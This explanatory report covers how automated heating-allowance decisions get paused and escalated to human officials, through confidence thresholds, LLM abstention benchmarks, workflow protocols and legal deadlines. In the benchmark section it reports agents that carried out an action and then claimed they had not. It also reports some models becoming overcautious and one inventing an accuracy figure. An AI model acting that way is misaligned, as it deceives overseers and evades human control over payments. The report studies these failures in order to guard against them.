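For Lind, the model gives "hardship" 0.62 and "no hardship" 0.38. Both answers remain, so Berg gets the case. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) analyse this use of the method in *Classification with Reject Option*. They treat two remaining answers as a sign that the case is ambiguous. If the cut-off is low enough, there can also be no answers left, which they treat as a sign that the case is unlike earlier ones.

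The method guarantees that the remaining answers include the right one in at least 95 percent of cases. This holds even for a poor model, which leaves both answers open more often. But as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, the figure is an average over many cases and over possible samples of old applications. The method does not guarantee that rate for Lind in particular, or for widows as a group. The guarantee also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. A new hardship rule or a jump in electricity prices can make that assumption false overnight.

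The 95 percent guarantee covers all cases, including those sent to a person, so more than 5 percent of the automated decisions can be wrong. When both answers remain, the right one is always among them, so all the errors fall on the other cases. Suppose both answers remain for 600 of 1,000 applicants and one answer remains for 400. An overall error rate of 5 percent means 50 errors, all among the 400, so the program gets 12.5 percent of its own decisions wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula, which subtracts the share of cases with no remaining answer from the permitted error rate, then divides the result by the share with exactly one. They found that several earlier papers had used incorrect versions. In one of their tests, no setting left exactly one answer in more than about 40 percent of cases.

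The town can estimate this figure from the counts alone, before it knows which decisions were right. It should do so before it tells the council that the system is "95 percent reliable".

### Do language models know when to ask?

A language-model agent that reads Lind's application may decide whether to continue or ask an official without producing a usable probability. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how well models make that choice.

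*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the work of a benefits office. It used 250 questions about unemployment benefit, written with the help of Colorado's labour department, and 56 percent of them deliberately left out essential facts. Four AI systems received the relevant law and the department's guidance. They got between 84 and 90 percent of the complete cases right, but correctly withheld a decision in an average of only 15 percent of the incomplete ones. The best, GPT 5.2, did so in 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

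Detailed instructions, including one to answer "inconclusive" when facts were missing, helped but made some models too cautious. With them, GPT 5.2 recognised 90 percent of incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85 to 68 percent. Splitting the task gave better results. One step listed what the law required, another checked each requirement against the facts, and a third reviewed the result. This reached 89 percent accuracy on both complete and incomplete cases. The method resembles an official's checklist more than a confidence threshold, and it identifies which fact is missing. The researchers made cases incomplete by cleanly removing facts, but real files contain vague and contradictory statements.

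DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure eight models had to be before they acted. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. The researchers then told it how accurate a simple rule was in comparable cases, and it chose to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91 percent. Neither size nor family predicted this threshold. A town that replaced one model with another could therefore multiply Berg's caseload, or nearly eliminate it, without changing any rules.

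In the same study, the researchers told models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation. This alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent. When the model could also reason at length, the share reached 79 percent. After training on worked cost calculations, it almost always chose correctly if the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, and the share fell to about 84 percent. Models evidently learn the arithmetic of Chow's rule easily, but getting a trustworthy value for p is much harder.

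Agents also have to notice missing information while they work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks and provided a tool for asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent with full information but 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 percent. The researchers trained a smaller model with rewards for useful questions, and it improved even on a type of task that was not in its training. Models also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), each of three models worked through 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

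*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested for excessive caution, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in which an agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, models were correct on 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when the action would change a record than when the task only called for a report.

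In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent carried out the action and then reported that it had not. This is rare, but serious for a program that can order payments. An agent's message that it has referred a case to an official doesn't prove that it left the decision to the official, so the software around the agent has to block the action.

Models released since these tests may be better at identifying which cases to send to a person. But models differ so much that an authority should test the exact one it plans to use on its own kind of case, and repeat the test with every new version.

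### When the probability misleads

All threshold methods need calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives a probability of 95 percent, about 95 percent are correct. Suppose the town's model is overconfident, and only 90 percent of those predictions are correct. The program then makes decisions with an expected error cost of 200 euros that Berg could have made for 100. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors.

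Overall averages can hide poor calibration. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, the accuracy inferred from how often GPT-5-mini escalated was 80 percent overall, close to the actual 78 percent. In individual conditions, however, the inferred accuracy was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on abusive comments.

A well-calibrated model can become unreliable when the applicants change. If heating costs double, households that used to manage will be in hardship, and a model trained on earlier winters may refuse them while reporting high confidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) warns against carrying results over to other populations and advises continued monitoring. The town can monitor its model as German tax offices do, by having officials fully examine a random sample of cases. If the program decided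 200 sampled cases at a stated confidence of 95 percent, about 10 should be wrong. If officials find 20 errors, the town should stop relying on the threshold until it has recalibrated the model.

Averages can also conceal unequal treatment. Suppose 900 applicants belong to a majority with many past cases and 100 to a minority with few. The program decides 800 of the majority's cases with 2 percent errors, and 50 of the minority's with 10 percent errors. Its overall error rate is only about 2.5 percent, but half of the minority must wait for an official, compared with a ninth of the majority, and the minority applicants who don't wait are five times as likely to get a wrong decision. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) first drew attention to this problem. Because a confidence threshold usually improves average accuracy, people notice the disparity only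 if they check each group separately.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that an uncertainty threshold can put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, because it sends some groups into slower and less consistent manual review. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that does this is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An authority would therefore have to show why it could not recalibrate the model or set separate thresholds instead. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the official every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but they concede that this may not improve decisions.

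Their comparison assumes that a person decides every case, with or without the prediction. In the town, confident cases never reach a person, so the two groups' experiences differ even more. Whether this harms the referred group depends on what the program would have decided. An applicant it would have wrongly refused gains from seeing Berg, while one it would have correctly paid waits several weeks longer. The town could also calibrate a conformal method separately for each group, but as Hullman and colleagues note, this takes more data, and the smallest groups have the least.

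The formula also assumes that a reviewer is available. If the threshold sends Berg more files than he can read, the town must either count the harm of waiting as one of the downsides of review or hire another reviewer. If it instead lowered the threshold until the files fit his working week, the staffing budget would determine how many errors applicants have to accept.

### Confidence does not confer authority

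Suppose another applicant, Ms Dahl, is over the income limit, seriously ill and newly unemployed. Officials have granted almost every similar application, and the model estimates the probability of hardship at 0.99. With a cut-off like the town's, each of the threshold methods would let the program decide. But German law would still rule out a fully automatic decision, and Finnish law would still require a person to assess the hardship, because neither law makes an exception for judgements that are easy to predict.

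The 0.99 predicts what officials would decide, but it does not give the program authority to decide for them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* likewise states that its method "does not authorise delegation of the underlying decision."

The cost formula is meaningless for discretion in the strict sense, because p is the probability that an answer is right. Once Berg had found hardship in Lind's case, 300 and 400 euros were both lawful, and a model could only predict which sum he would choose. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out that a probability can express either the chance that the model is wrong or the share of people who would give each answer. If a model returns 0.5 for 300 euros, it may have been trained on too few similar cases, which more data could fix. Or half the officials may choose 300 euros, and more data would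 not remove that disagreement.

Conversely, a program can be uncertain where the law leaves no choice. If a scanned payslip could read 1,400 or 1,900 euros, a clerk can ask for a better copy. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore distinguishes several reasons for an agent to stop, including a missing instruction, a fact it cannot confirm and an action nobody has authorised it to take. Better data can remove doubts about a payslip, but an agent with every fact in Dahl's file would still lack authorisation.

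If the model agrees with officials in 99 of 100 cases, the legislature has a good reason to turn the clearest situations into fixed entitlements, which a program could apply without taking Berg's time or delaying Dahl's money. Until it does, the town must follow the clause as it stands. High agreement with past decisions is also weak evidence that the model will be right about an unusual applicant. A model that reads only the registers may return "no hardship" for Lind with 0.97 confidence, because it never receives what she wrote in the text box. A confidence trigger would not send her case to a person, because the model lacks the fact that should have made it uncertain.

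*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) puts the question of whether a person must keep control of the final decision before any choice of method. The town's program should follow the same order. It first checks whether the case has reached a condition that the law reserves for an official, and if so, it stops regardless of the model's confidence. It compares the probability with the threshold only in the remaining cases. Berg therefore receives every case he has to decide, plus any others where the model's confidence is too low.

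The score can still influence Berg once he has the file. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, warns that confident classifications can make officers think they have less discretion. If Berg sees 0.99 beside Dahl's name, he may treat the hardship as settled and move on to the amount. This is another reason to withhold the score until he has recorded his own finding.

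## Pausing the process and notifying the official

When the heating-allowance program reaches Ms Lind's failed income check, it has to send Mr Berg one question and pause her case until he answers. He may need a week. In that time the server may restart, Lind may send more papers, and Berg may fall ill. The program therefore has to save the state of the case to a database, stop, and resume from that saved state when the answer arrives.

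### The states of a paused case

| State | What causes it | What the program saves | What may not happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Lind applies | Each fact, with its source and time | Anything that settles the hardship question |
| Suspended | The income check fails | The facts, the version of the rules, the open question and the step where the program stopped | A letter, a payment or a message to another authority |
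| Assigned | The program finds an official with authority over the case | His name and the time of the notice | An answer from anyone without that authority |
| Opened | Berg opens the file | The version of the file he sees | Unannounced changes to that version |
| Decided | Berg submits his finding and the amount | Both answers, his reasons and his identity | Changes to his answers without a new decision |
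| Resumed | The facts still match those Berg saw | The result of that check | A second use of the same answer |
| Closed | The decision goes out, or Lind withdraws | The outcome and how it came about | A late answer that restarts the case |

Lind can't tell "assigned" from "opened", but the two states call for different action. If Berg hasn't opened the file after several days, he may be away, and someone else should take the case. If he has opened it, he may be waiting for the payslip he asked Lind for, in which case she needs a reminder.

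From the failed income check onwards, the program could look like this:

```
when the income check fails:
    save facts, rules version and open question
    state = SUSPENDED
    official = competent official, or else head of unit
    state = ASSIGNED
    notify official
    stop

when a person opens the case:
    if person is not the assigned official: reject
    save the version shown
    state = OPENED

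when a person submits hardship, amount and reasons:
    if state is not OPENED: reject
    if person is not the assigned official: reject
    if an answer or the reasons are missing: reject
    save answers
    state = DECIDED

when state becomes DECIDED:
    look up the facts again
    if they differ from the version shown:
        state = ASSIGNED
        notify official of the change
        stop
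    state = RESUMED
    if hardship is "yes": order payment, once per case number
    send letter
    state = CLOSED

every morning:
    for each case in SUSPENDED, ASSIGNED or OPENED:
        if overdue: remind or reassign
```

The program saves the case before it notifies anyone, so a crash between the two steps delays the notice but doesn't lose the application. It issues a payment or a letter only after the assigned official answers. The morning routine can send reminders and reassign cases, but it can't decide them. "Once per case number" means that the payment ledger rejects a second order for the same case, so the program can safely repeat that step after a crash.

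### User tasks and timers in BPMN

Many workflow products run processes drawn in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard from the industry consortium OMG. Berg's part would be a "user task", which OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) Version 2.0* (2011) defines as work that a person performs with the help of software and receives through some kind of task list. The next step on that path starts only after he completes the task.

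A "send task" looks similar on the diagram but is complete as soon as the message is sent. If a designer uses one labelled "inform official", Berg is told about the case but the process doesn't stop.

Parallel paths can cause a worse mistake. Suppose the town wants to save time by preparing the letter while Berg considers the hardship, and the designer draws both paths into the step "order payment". Under BPMN, a step with several incoming arrows starts each time a path reaches it, without waiting for the others. The town would pay Lind before Berg had answered, and then pay her again. To prevent this, the designer has to precede the payment with a gateway that waits for both paths.

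The designer can also attach a timer to the edge of Berg's task. Red Hat's *BPMN 2.0 Notation* lists a duration and a repeating cycle among the timer settings, and an attribute called "cancelActivity" for events attached in this way. If the attribute is true, the timer ends Berg's task and the process continues along the timer's own path. If it is false, his task stays open and the timer only starts a side path, such as a reminder. A town that only meant to remind Berg could therefore take the question away from him by setting the attribute to true. BPMN also has an "escalation event", which signals to a surrounding process that something needs attention. The town could use it to notify the head of the unit about an overdue case.

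### Task states and deadlines in WS-HumanTask

While BPMN describes where the process waits, WS-HumanTask, a standard from the consortium OASIS, describes what happens to the official's task in the meantime. Under OASIS's *Web Services* (2010), a new task is "Created". It becomes "Ready" when several people may take it, "Reserved" when one person has it, and "InProgress" when that person starts work. It normally ends as "Completed" or "Failed". Software that follows the standard must reject any operation that doesn't fit the current state, such as completing a task that no one has started.

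The standard also has a "Suspended" state, but it means that the official has put his own task on hold. Berg could ask Lind for a payslip and suspend his task for a week. The town's process has already been waiting since the income check failed, and it keeps waiting after he resumes the task.

A task can have one deadline for starting and another for finishing, both counted from when the task is created. The start deadline no longer applies once work begins. If the town set only a start deadline, Berg could open Lind's file on the second day, put it aside, and never trigger another alert.

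OASIS illustrates the start deadline with an insurance-style claim that nobody has begun to examine within three days. If the claim is below 10,000, the people who could take the task get a reminder, and for urgent claims the regional manager gets a notice too. If it is 10,000 or more, the task passes to a named colleague. The standard allows only two responses to a missed deadline, notification and reassignment, and neither approves or refuses the claim. A designer can still mark a task as skippable, so the town has to make sure that the hardship task isn't marked this way.

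### How AI agents pause

If a language-model agent handles Lind's application, it may work with other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between them. A2A's *Life of a Task* distinguishes interrupted states, from which a task can continue, from terminal states, from which it can't. An agent that needs an answer sets the task to "input-required", which is an interrupted state. Completed, cancelled, rejected and failed tasks are in terminal states, so any follow-up has to be a new task, which may refer to the old one. The agent must therefore interrupt Lind's task rather than mark it as failed. If it does mark the task as failed, the town needs a new one but should keep her original application number and date.

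A second interrupted state, "auth-required", lets an agent ask for authorisation mid-task. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the request can pass along a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. By design, A2A does not specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how it can be revoked. If Berg authorised "the hardship payment", the protocol alone would not settle whether he meant this winter's 300 euros or every later payment to Lind. Although A2A treats the state as an interruption, the agent framework AG2 reports it as one of three "terminal-state errors", so a town using AG2 would need code that catches the error and keeps the case open.

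The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, changed how it pauses in July 2026. Under its *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a tool that needs more information returns the result "input_required", and the original request ends. The program that called the tool collects the answer and sends the whole request again with a block of saved state. Because the caller handles that block, the tool must treat it as possibly altered by an attacker. The block should also name the person it belongs to, identify the original request, and expire after a short time.

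A short expiry is sensible for a login but awkward for a hardship question, because the saved state may no longer be valid if Berg answers after two weeks. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for longer jobs, suits the town better. The server must store a task durably before it gives the caller the task's number. If Berg answers the hardship question but leaves out the amount, the task can stay in "input_required" until he supplies it. Tasks can also have a time limit, after which the server may mark them as failed and delete them. The documentation's examples use limits of one minute and one hour. The town would have to set no limit, and would still have to keep Lind's case in its own database.

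In each of these protocols, the state alone does not prove that an official answered. MCP allows the answer to come from the user "or other sources", and Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes a software library that answers such requests automatically once a developer has registered a handler. The handler could show Berg a form or call another model. The "user" might also be Lind herself, or a clerk with no power to decide. The town therefore needs separate proof, such as Berg's login to the case system.

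The calling system also has to send its own reminders. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) lets a tool request input only while it is processing a request from the caller, so that nobody gets an unexpected prompt. An idle tool therefore can't contact Berg again a week later.

### Who gets the notice

The notice has to reach someone with legal authority over the case under the law and the town's rules of organisation. Workflow software can identify that person only from lists that someone has entered. Addressing the notice to an office, such as "officials for heating allowances", is safer than addressing it to Berg by name, because the list can then change with the staff. If the software finds nobody to assign the task to, WS-HumanTask still requires it to create the task, and an administrator then has to nominate someone. Until that happens, Lind's case has no official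 assigned to it, so the pseudocode falls back on the head of the unit.

If Berg is away, the case should go to a substitute with the same authority. JBoss, which publishes open-source workflow software, describes automatically reassigning tasks when people are on holiday or too busy. The new assignees replace the old ones, and the task returns to "Ready" even if someone had already taken it. The town would want Berg's notes and the payslip to move with the task, so that the substitute doesn't ask Lind for the payslip again.

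Reassignment can also send a case to someone without the authority to decide it. Under WS-HumanTask, an official may delegate a task to a colleague, and if the colleague isn't on the list of people who may perform the task, the software must add her. This is convenient in a company, but in a public authority it would let an official pass a hardship decision to a trainee whom no rule authorises to make it. The program should therefore check authority again whenever a case is reassigned, and once more when the answer arrives.

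Some decisions need approval from two officials. If the town required a second official to confirm every hardship award, the process would notify that official only after Berg had submitted his finding, and would stay suspended until both had answered. WS-HumanTask supports this with tasks that go to people in sequence and with "excluded owners", who may not take a task. The town would exclude Berg from the second task so that he couldn't confirm his own decision, and from both tasks if Lind were his cousin.

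Other people may only need to be informed, not to act. The head of the unit might want a list of overdue cases, and Lind should hear that an official has her application. Neither message should count as notifying the official who has to decide.

### What the notice should contain

A notice that reads "Case 4417 requires your approval" makes Berg work out for himself why he has the case. A better one would contain the following:

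| Part | Content for Lind's case |
|---|---|
| Reason for the stop | The household's income is 25,100 euros. The limit is 24,000 euros, and the program may not apply the hardship clause. |
| Question | Would a refusal cause special hardship? If so, how much of the 400 euros should the town pay? |
| Evidence | The register entries with their dates, and Lind's own statement in full |
| Deadline | Please answer by 17 November. On 18 November the case passes to your substitute. |
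| Available outcomes | Hardship, with an amount and reasons. No hardship, with reasons. More information needed. I may not decide this case. |

The wording of the question determines what Berg's answer means. If the program asks "Confirm refusal?", a "yes" might mean that he considered the hardship and rejected it, or only that the income figure is correct.

The last two outcomes are easy to forget. In OASIS's example of an approval task, the approver of a mortgage either approves or rejects it. If those are the only options, an official who needs a payslip has to reject the application, guess, or leave the task untouched, and an untouched task looks like neglect in the database. An official with a conflict of interest has the same problem.

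The evidence should include Lind's own words, because a summary might leave out the electric heating or the date of her husband's death. Those details are better kept in the case system, where the town controls who reads them, and the email can carry just the case number, the deadline and a link. The protocols have fields for much of this information. MCP can send a form with a message and required entries, and an early version of A2A's specification recommended that a request for further credentials explain what the agent needs. But the town has to supply the legal reason for the stop.

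### If nobody answers

Suppose 17 November passes without an answer. The town's program could respond in five ways.

| Response | What Lind gets | Who settles the hardship question |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Nothing until Berg returns | Berg |
| Remind | Nothing yet, though Berg may only have forgotten | Berg |
| Reassign | An answer from a colleague | The substitute |
| Refuse | A refusal that she has to challenge | Nobody |
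| Approve | Money, in an amount that the program's designer chose | Nobody |

If Berg doesn't respond, the program can wait, remind him or reassign the case, and an official's approval is still required. If it instead refuses or approves the application by default, his silence is enough to produce a decision, and he can only prevent it by acting in time. By Baum and Laux's test, the town then has a power to override, even if the screen still displays "approval required". Berg may still answer 95 of every 100 cases, but applicants in the other five get a decision on hardship that no official made.

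If a programmer sets a timer to "refuse after ten days" when an official doesn't respond, applicants are unlikely to find out. A statute may treat an authority's silence as approval, but in that case the legislature has chosen the default and people can read it in the law. Using a timer to decide a hardship clause would be unlawful in Germany and Finland, since both countries require a person to make that judgement.

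A power to override may also fail in practice. If the town built it on MCP tasks, Berg would veto a decision by sending a request to cancel the task. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so Berg could see a confirmation on his screen and the refusal could still go out.

Reminders and reassignment don't help if the whole office is overloaded. In that case, the town could make a provisional payment to anyone whose hardship question has been open for, say, ten working days. Berg would still decide the question. A program can apply this rule if the town's rules allow it, because it only has to compare two dates.

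### What can go wrong during the pause

The first danger is that the program may act before it stops. Suppose it reports "not eligible" to the electricity supplier as soon as the income check fails, and the supplier cancels Lind's discount. Berg can still grant the allowance, but Lind has already lost the discount. BPMN lets designers attach "compensation" activities that run only when the process has to undo an earlier step. These can reverse a ledger entry, but not the effect on Lind of reading a refusal. It is safer to put every step that affects people or systems outside the program after the last escalation point.

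MCP's method needs particular care because the caller sends the whole request again after the pause. If the tool charged a fee or sent a message before it paused for an answer, it may do so again. The recommended checks on the saved state limit who can use it and for how long, but they alone don't ensure that it is used only once. A tool that pays out money has to keep its own record of the answers it has used.

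Notices also get lost. An email may end up in a spam folder, and WS-HumanTask describes its notifications as "fire-and-forget", meaning that the sender doesn't wait for an acknowledgment. The case must therefore appear in a work list whether or not the notice arrives. According to Agentic Portal's *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, an A2A server typically sends a notice when a task needs input, and the client then fetches the full task. If the notice is lost, the client can still find the task by using a request, documented in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, that lists tasks by their current state. A daily search for all cases that need input would find those whose notices were lost.

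Facts can change while the case waits. Suppose Lind's adult son, who is registered at her address, applies for the allowance on 9 November and the program pays him. A household may receive the allowance only once, so Berg's 300 euros on 11 November would break the rules, even though everything he saw was correct when he opened the file. A change can also help Lind. If the tax office corrects her household's income to 23,600 euros, she is entitled to the full 400 and the hardship question no longer matters. The program should then restart the case rather than pay the reduced sum. But it shouldn't restart a case over a new telephone number, so the town has to list in advance which facts matter.

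The last failure is recording an approval that the payment didn't depend on. Suppose the payment run leaves on Friday evening, Berg says "that's fine" on the telephone, and a clerk ticks the approval box on Monday. The file now shows an approval, but if Berg had hesitated on Monday, the money would already have gone. The program should take the time of approval from its own clock and prevent anyone from entering an earlier one. If an emergency requires payment before approval, the file should show an exception with the true times.

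### Must approval be a technical precondition?

In *LERA*, Liu (2026) argues that such failures occur because most automated systems can act by default, and human judgement is an addition that people can delay, bypass or record afterwards. Liu calls this "default-execute" and proposes "default-block", in which the system can't act until someone has judged that it may. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which lets no current flow until it is closed.

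In Liu's design, a judgement layer determines whether an action may go ahead but can't carry it out. Every action must pass through a gate, which opens only on a verifiable signal from that layer. Liu's first axiom is that a system's ability to act doesn't give it permission to act, so under this axiom the town's program can calculate Lind's refusal but may not send it. The second is that action must result from judgement, not merely follow it, so Berg's signature on Monday can't authorise a letter that went out on Friday.

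The paper reports no implementation or test, but its claims can be partly checked against existing standards. Liu's claim that approval workflows and other forms of human involvement leave a system able to act by default is too sweeping. A BPMN user task on the only path to the payment does block it, and WS-HumanTask requires software to reject operations that a task's current state does not allow. Liu is right, however, that the word "approval" in a workflow does not guarantee that the system will wait. A diagram that looks much the same would let the payment through if it used a send task, a timer that cancels Berg's task, or two paths that merge without a gateway.

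Liu also insists that the gate must be more than an "if–else construct". This can't be literally true, because every software gate is ultimately a check of this kind, but the town can place the check where the program can't change it. The payment ledger could be a separate system that rejects any hardship payment without an approval signed through Berg's login, and the service that sends letters could apply the same check to refusals. A faulty program, or an agent that misreports its own actions, could then produce any number of payment orders without paying anyone. The town's administrators could still alter the ledger, but one programmer's mistake would no longer be enough to bypass the check.

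The gate doesn't specify who may approve. Liu doesn't allow the system to make the judgement, and permits algorithms and rules only as inputs alongside human judgement, but otherwise lets those who govern the system choose who judges. A town could therefore follow the design and still name a clerk who has no legal power to decide on hardship. Where the law reserves the judgement for an official, the gate must check that the signature belongs to someone with authority over the case. It can't check whether that person read the file, and Liu expressly leaves the quality of the judgement out of scope.

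A circuit breaker is also a good model only where doing nothing is safe. Liu accepts delay in exchange for control over high-risk actions with irreversible consequences. But delay itself harms Lind, because a blocked payment leaves her as cold as a refused one. The town should therefore put the gate in front of refusals and hardship awards, where the law requires Berg's judgement, and leave the routine payment to Lind's neighbour outside it. A provisional payment under a fixed rule should have its own route to the ledger, so that Lind can heat her house while she waits for Berg's decision.

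## The waiting period: deadlines, queues and records

The heating-allowance program can hold Ms Lind's case for as long as Mr Berg takes to answer, but the town still has to decide it by the legal deadline. Suspending the case in the town's software doesn't stop that deadline unless a statute provides for it. Lind applied on 3 November, so the town has had her case since that day, even if no official hears of it until a week later.

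### The duty to decide without undue delay

Finland sets no general deadline in days or weeks. Section 23 of its *Administrative Procedure Act* (2003), in the Finnish Ministry of Justice's translation, requires an authority to consider a matter "without undue delay". The matter becomes pending when the application reaches the competent authority, so passing it from the program to Berg doesn't restart the waiting period.

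The authority must also tell a party on request when it expects to decide, and answer questions about progress. Under section 23a, it must estimate how long each of its main types of case that only a party can start will take, unless a statute already sets a time limit. A single estimate works badly once a program decides most cases. If 900 of 1,000 applicants get their money the next day, an estimate of one day is accurate for them but doesn't help Lind. The town should calculate a separate estimate for cases that go to an official. When she calls on 5 November, the clerk also needs to see that her case is suspended and how many others are ahead of it.

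Whether a delay is "undue" depends on its cause. Berg may need several days to obtain a payslip and think about it, but a three-week delay because nobody noticed a lost message is harder to defend. The act addresses one common cause, the disqualification of an official, by requiring the authority to replace that official without delay. If Lind were Berg's sister, the town couldn't leave her file with him until he reported the relationship.

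In Germany, section 75 of the code of administrative court procedure generally lets an applicant sue once three months have passed without a decision. The authority then needs a sufficient reason for the delay, and courts don't normally accept a lasting staff shortage as one.

### When silence counts as approval

Some laws give the applicant what she asked for if the authority misses its deadline. Under section 42a of Germany's general procedure act, an approval counts as granted once the deadline passes, if another legal provision requires this and the application is specific enough. The period is three months unless a provision sets a different one, and it begins when the authority receives the complete documents. The authority may extend it once if the matter is difficult, but must give reasons and tell the applicant in time.

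In a hypothetical case, a café owner, Ms Adler, applies to put tables on the pavement in a German town where deemed approval applies to such permits. Her complete application arrives on 2 March. The program stops the same day because an official has to judge whether pedestrians would have enough room, but the file stays unopened in a work list. At the end of 2 June Adler has her permit, although no official has assessed the space left for pedestrians.

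Legally, the official has only a power to override, which lapses after three months. Section 35a rules out a timer that refuses the application on 1 June, but the town can use a timer to warn the head of the unit in early May. The program shouldn't extend the period for every late file, because a backlog doesn't make a matter difficult.

Deemed approval currently applies only where a legal provision orders it. The federal and state governments agreed in December 2025 to make it the default. According to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a progress report dated 25 June, the interior ministry had drafted the wording and was discussing it with its counterparts in the states. The ministry hoped to put a bill before the federal cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The plan also includes deemed completeness, under which an application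 counts as complete if the authority doesn't object in time. Without deemed completeness, an authority could delay the start of the period by asking for another document in the eleventh week.

The change would protect applicants from offices that don't answer, but pedestrians and neighbours would bear more of the risk. They can still contest a deemed permit under the ordinary rules on appeals, but they first have to find out that it exists, and there may be no reasoned decision to challenge. An authority that escalates permit applications would therefore need to know the legal deadline for every file in the queue, and officials should process the files in order of deadline rather than arrival.

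### Waiting for the applicant and waiting for the official

The law treats time taken by the applicant differently. In Finland, an authority that receives an incomplete application must ask for the missing information and set a time limit, unless it can decide without that information. The limit must be long enough for the kind of matter, and the applicant can ask for more time. The authority must also warn her that it may decide even if she doesn't reply. If Berg asks Lind for a payslip by 16 November, the days she takes to send it are hardly undue delay by the town. If she sends nothing, he can decide using the information he has.

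Under section 42a, missing documents have a stronger effect, because the three months don't begin until the papers are complete. An internal pause doesn't delay the deadline under either law. Lind can send the missing payslip, but she can't shorten Berg's queue. If that queue paused the deadline, an authority could extend any deadline by employing too few officials, and applicants whose cases need judgement would in effect have no deadline.

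An agent that uses the A2A protocol may report the same status, "input-required", whether it needs a payslip from Lind or a finding from Berg. The town should record whose input is missing, since only Lind's can affect the deadline. It should also record when it asked for that input. If Berg opens the file after six days and only then notices that he needs a payslip, the first six days remain the town's responsibility.

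### ETIAS: a time limit for every step

ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, has time limits measured in hours. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the central system first checks that the traveller has filled in the form and paid the fee. It then compares their data with European and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically.

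A match, which the regulation calls a hit, goes to a central unit, whose staff check whether the data correspond. If they don't and there is no other hit, the staff delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation. If they do, or if doubts about the traveller's identity remain, the file goes to the national unit of one member state. This is usually a state that supplied the data behind the hit, or otherwise the state where the traveller intends to stay first. If a traveller answers "yes" to a question about criminal convictions and has no other hit, the file goes straight to a national unit.

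The national unit doesn't always have a choice. It must refuse if the EU's police and border database, SIS, lists the passport as stolen or contains an order to refuse the traveller entry. For most other hits, its staff assess the risk and decide. They must assess each traveller individually, and the unit may never decide automatically because of a risk indicator. The European Parliament and Council set these limits for the stages after the automatic check:

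| Step | Who has to act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a hit is real | Central unit | 12 hours from receiving the file |
| Give an opinion, if consulted | Other member states or Europol | 60 hours from the notice |
| Decide, or ask for more information | National unit | 96 hours from the submission of an admissible application |
| Supply the information | Traveller | 10 days from receiving the request |
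| Decide after the reply | National unit | 96 hours from the reply |
| Invite the traveller to an interview, in exceptional cases | National unit | 72 hours from the reply |
| Hold the interview | Traveller and interviewer | 10 days from the invitation |
| Decide after the interview | National unit | 48 hours from the interview |

The first 96 hours include the time the other offices take. Suppose a traveller applies at 9:00 on Monday and the system reports a hit at once. If the central unit uses all its 12 hours, another member state receives the request for an opinion at 21:00 and has until 9:00 on Thursday to reply. The national unit must decide by 9:00 on Friday, which may leave it only 24 hours after the opinion arrives. The regulation counts hours rather than working days, so an application made on Friday evening loses half of its 96 hours to the weekend.

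A request for information gives the national unit a new 96 hours, counted from the traveller's reply. To limit requests made only to gain time, the regulation restricts the unit to items that the assessment needs and that appear on a list fixed in advance. If everyone uses the full time and the unit also requires an interview, the case takes 4 + 10 + 3 + 10 + 2 = 29 days. The traveller controls the 10 days for her reply and part of the 10 days before the interview.

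Silence has different effects at different stages. At the consultation stage, if a member state or Europol doesn't reply within 60 hours, the regulation treats this as a positive opinion. A consulted state can force a refusal by sending a negative opinion in time, but the national unit may depart from Europol's negative opinion if it gives reasons. This default is defensible because a person in the national unit still has to decide and can refuse on their own assessment. However, if the state that supplied the data sends a warning late, its silence has already counted as approval.

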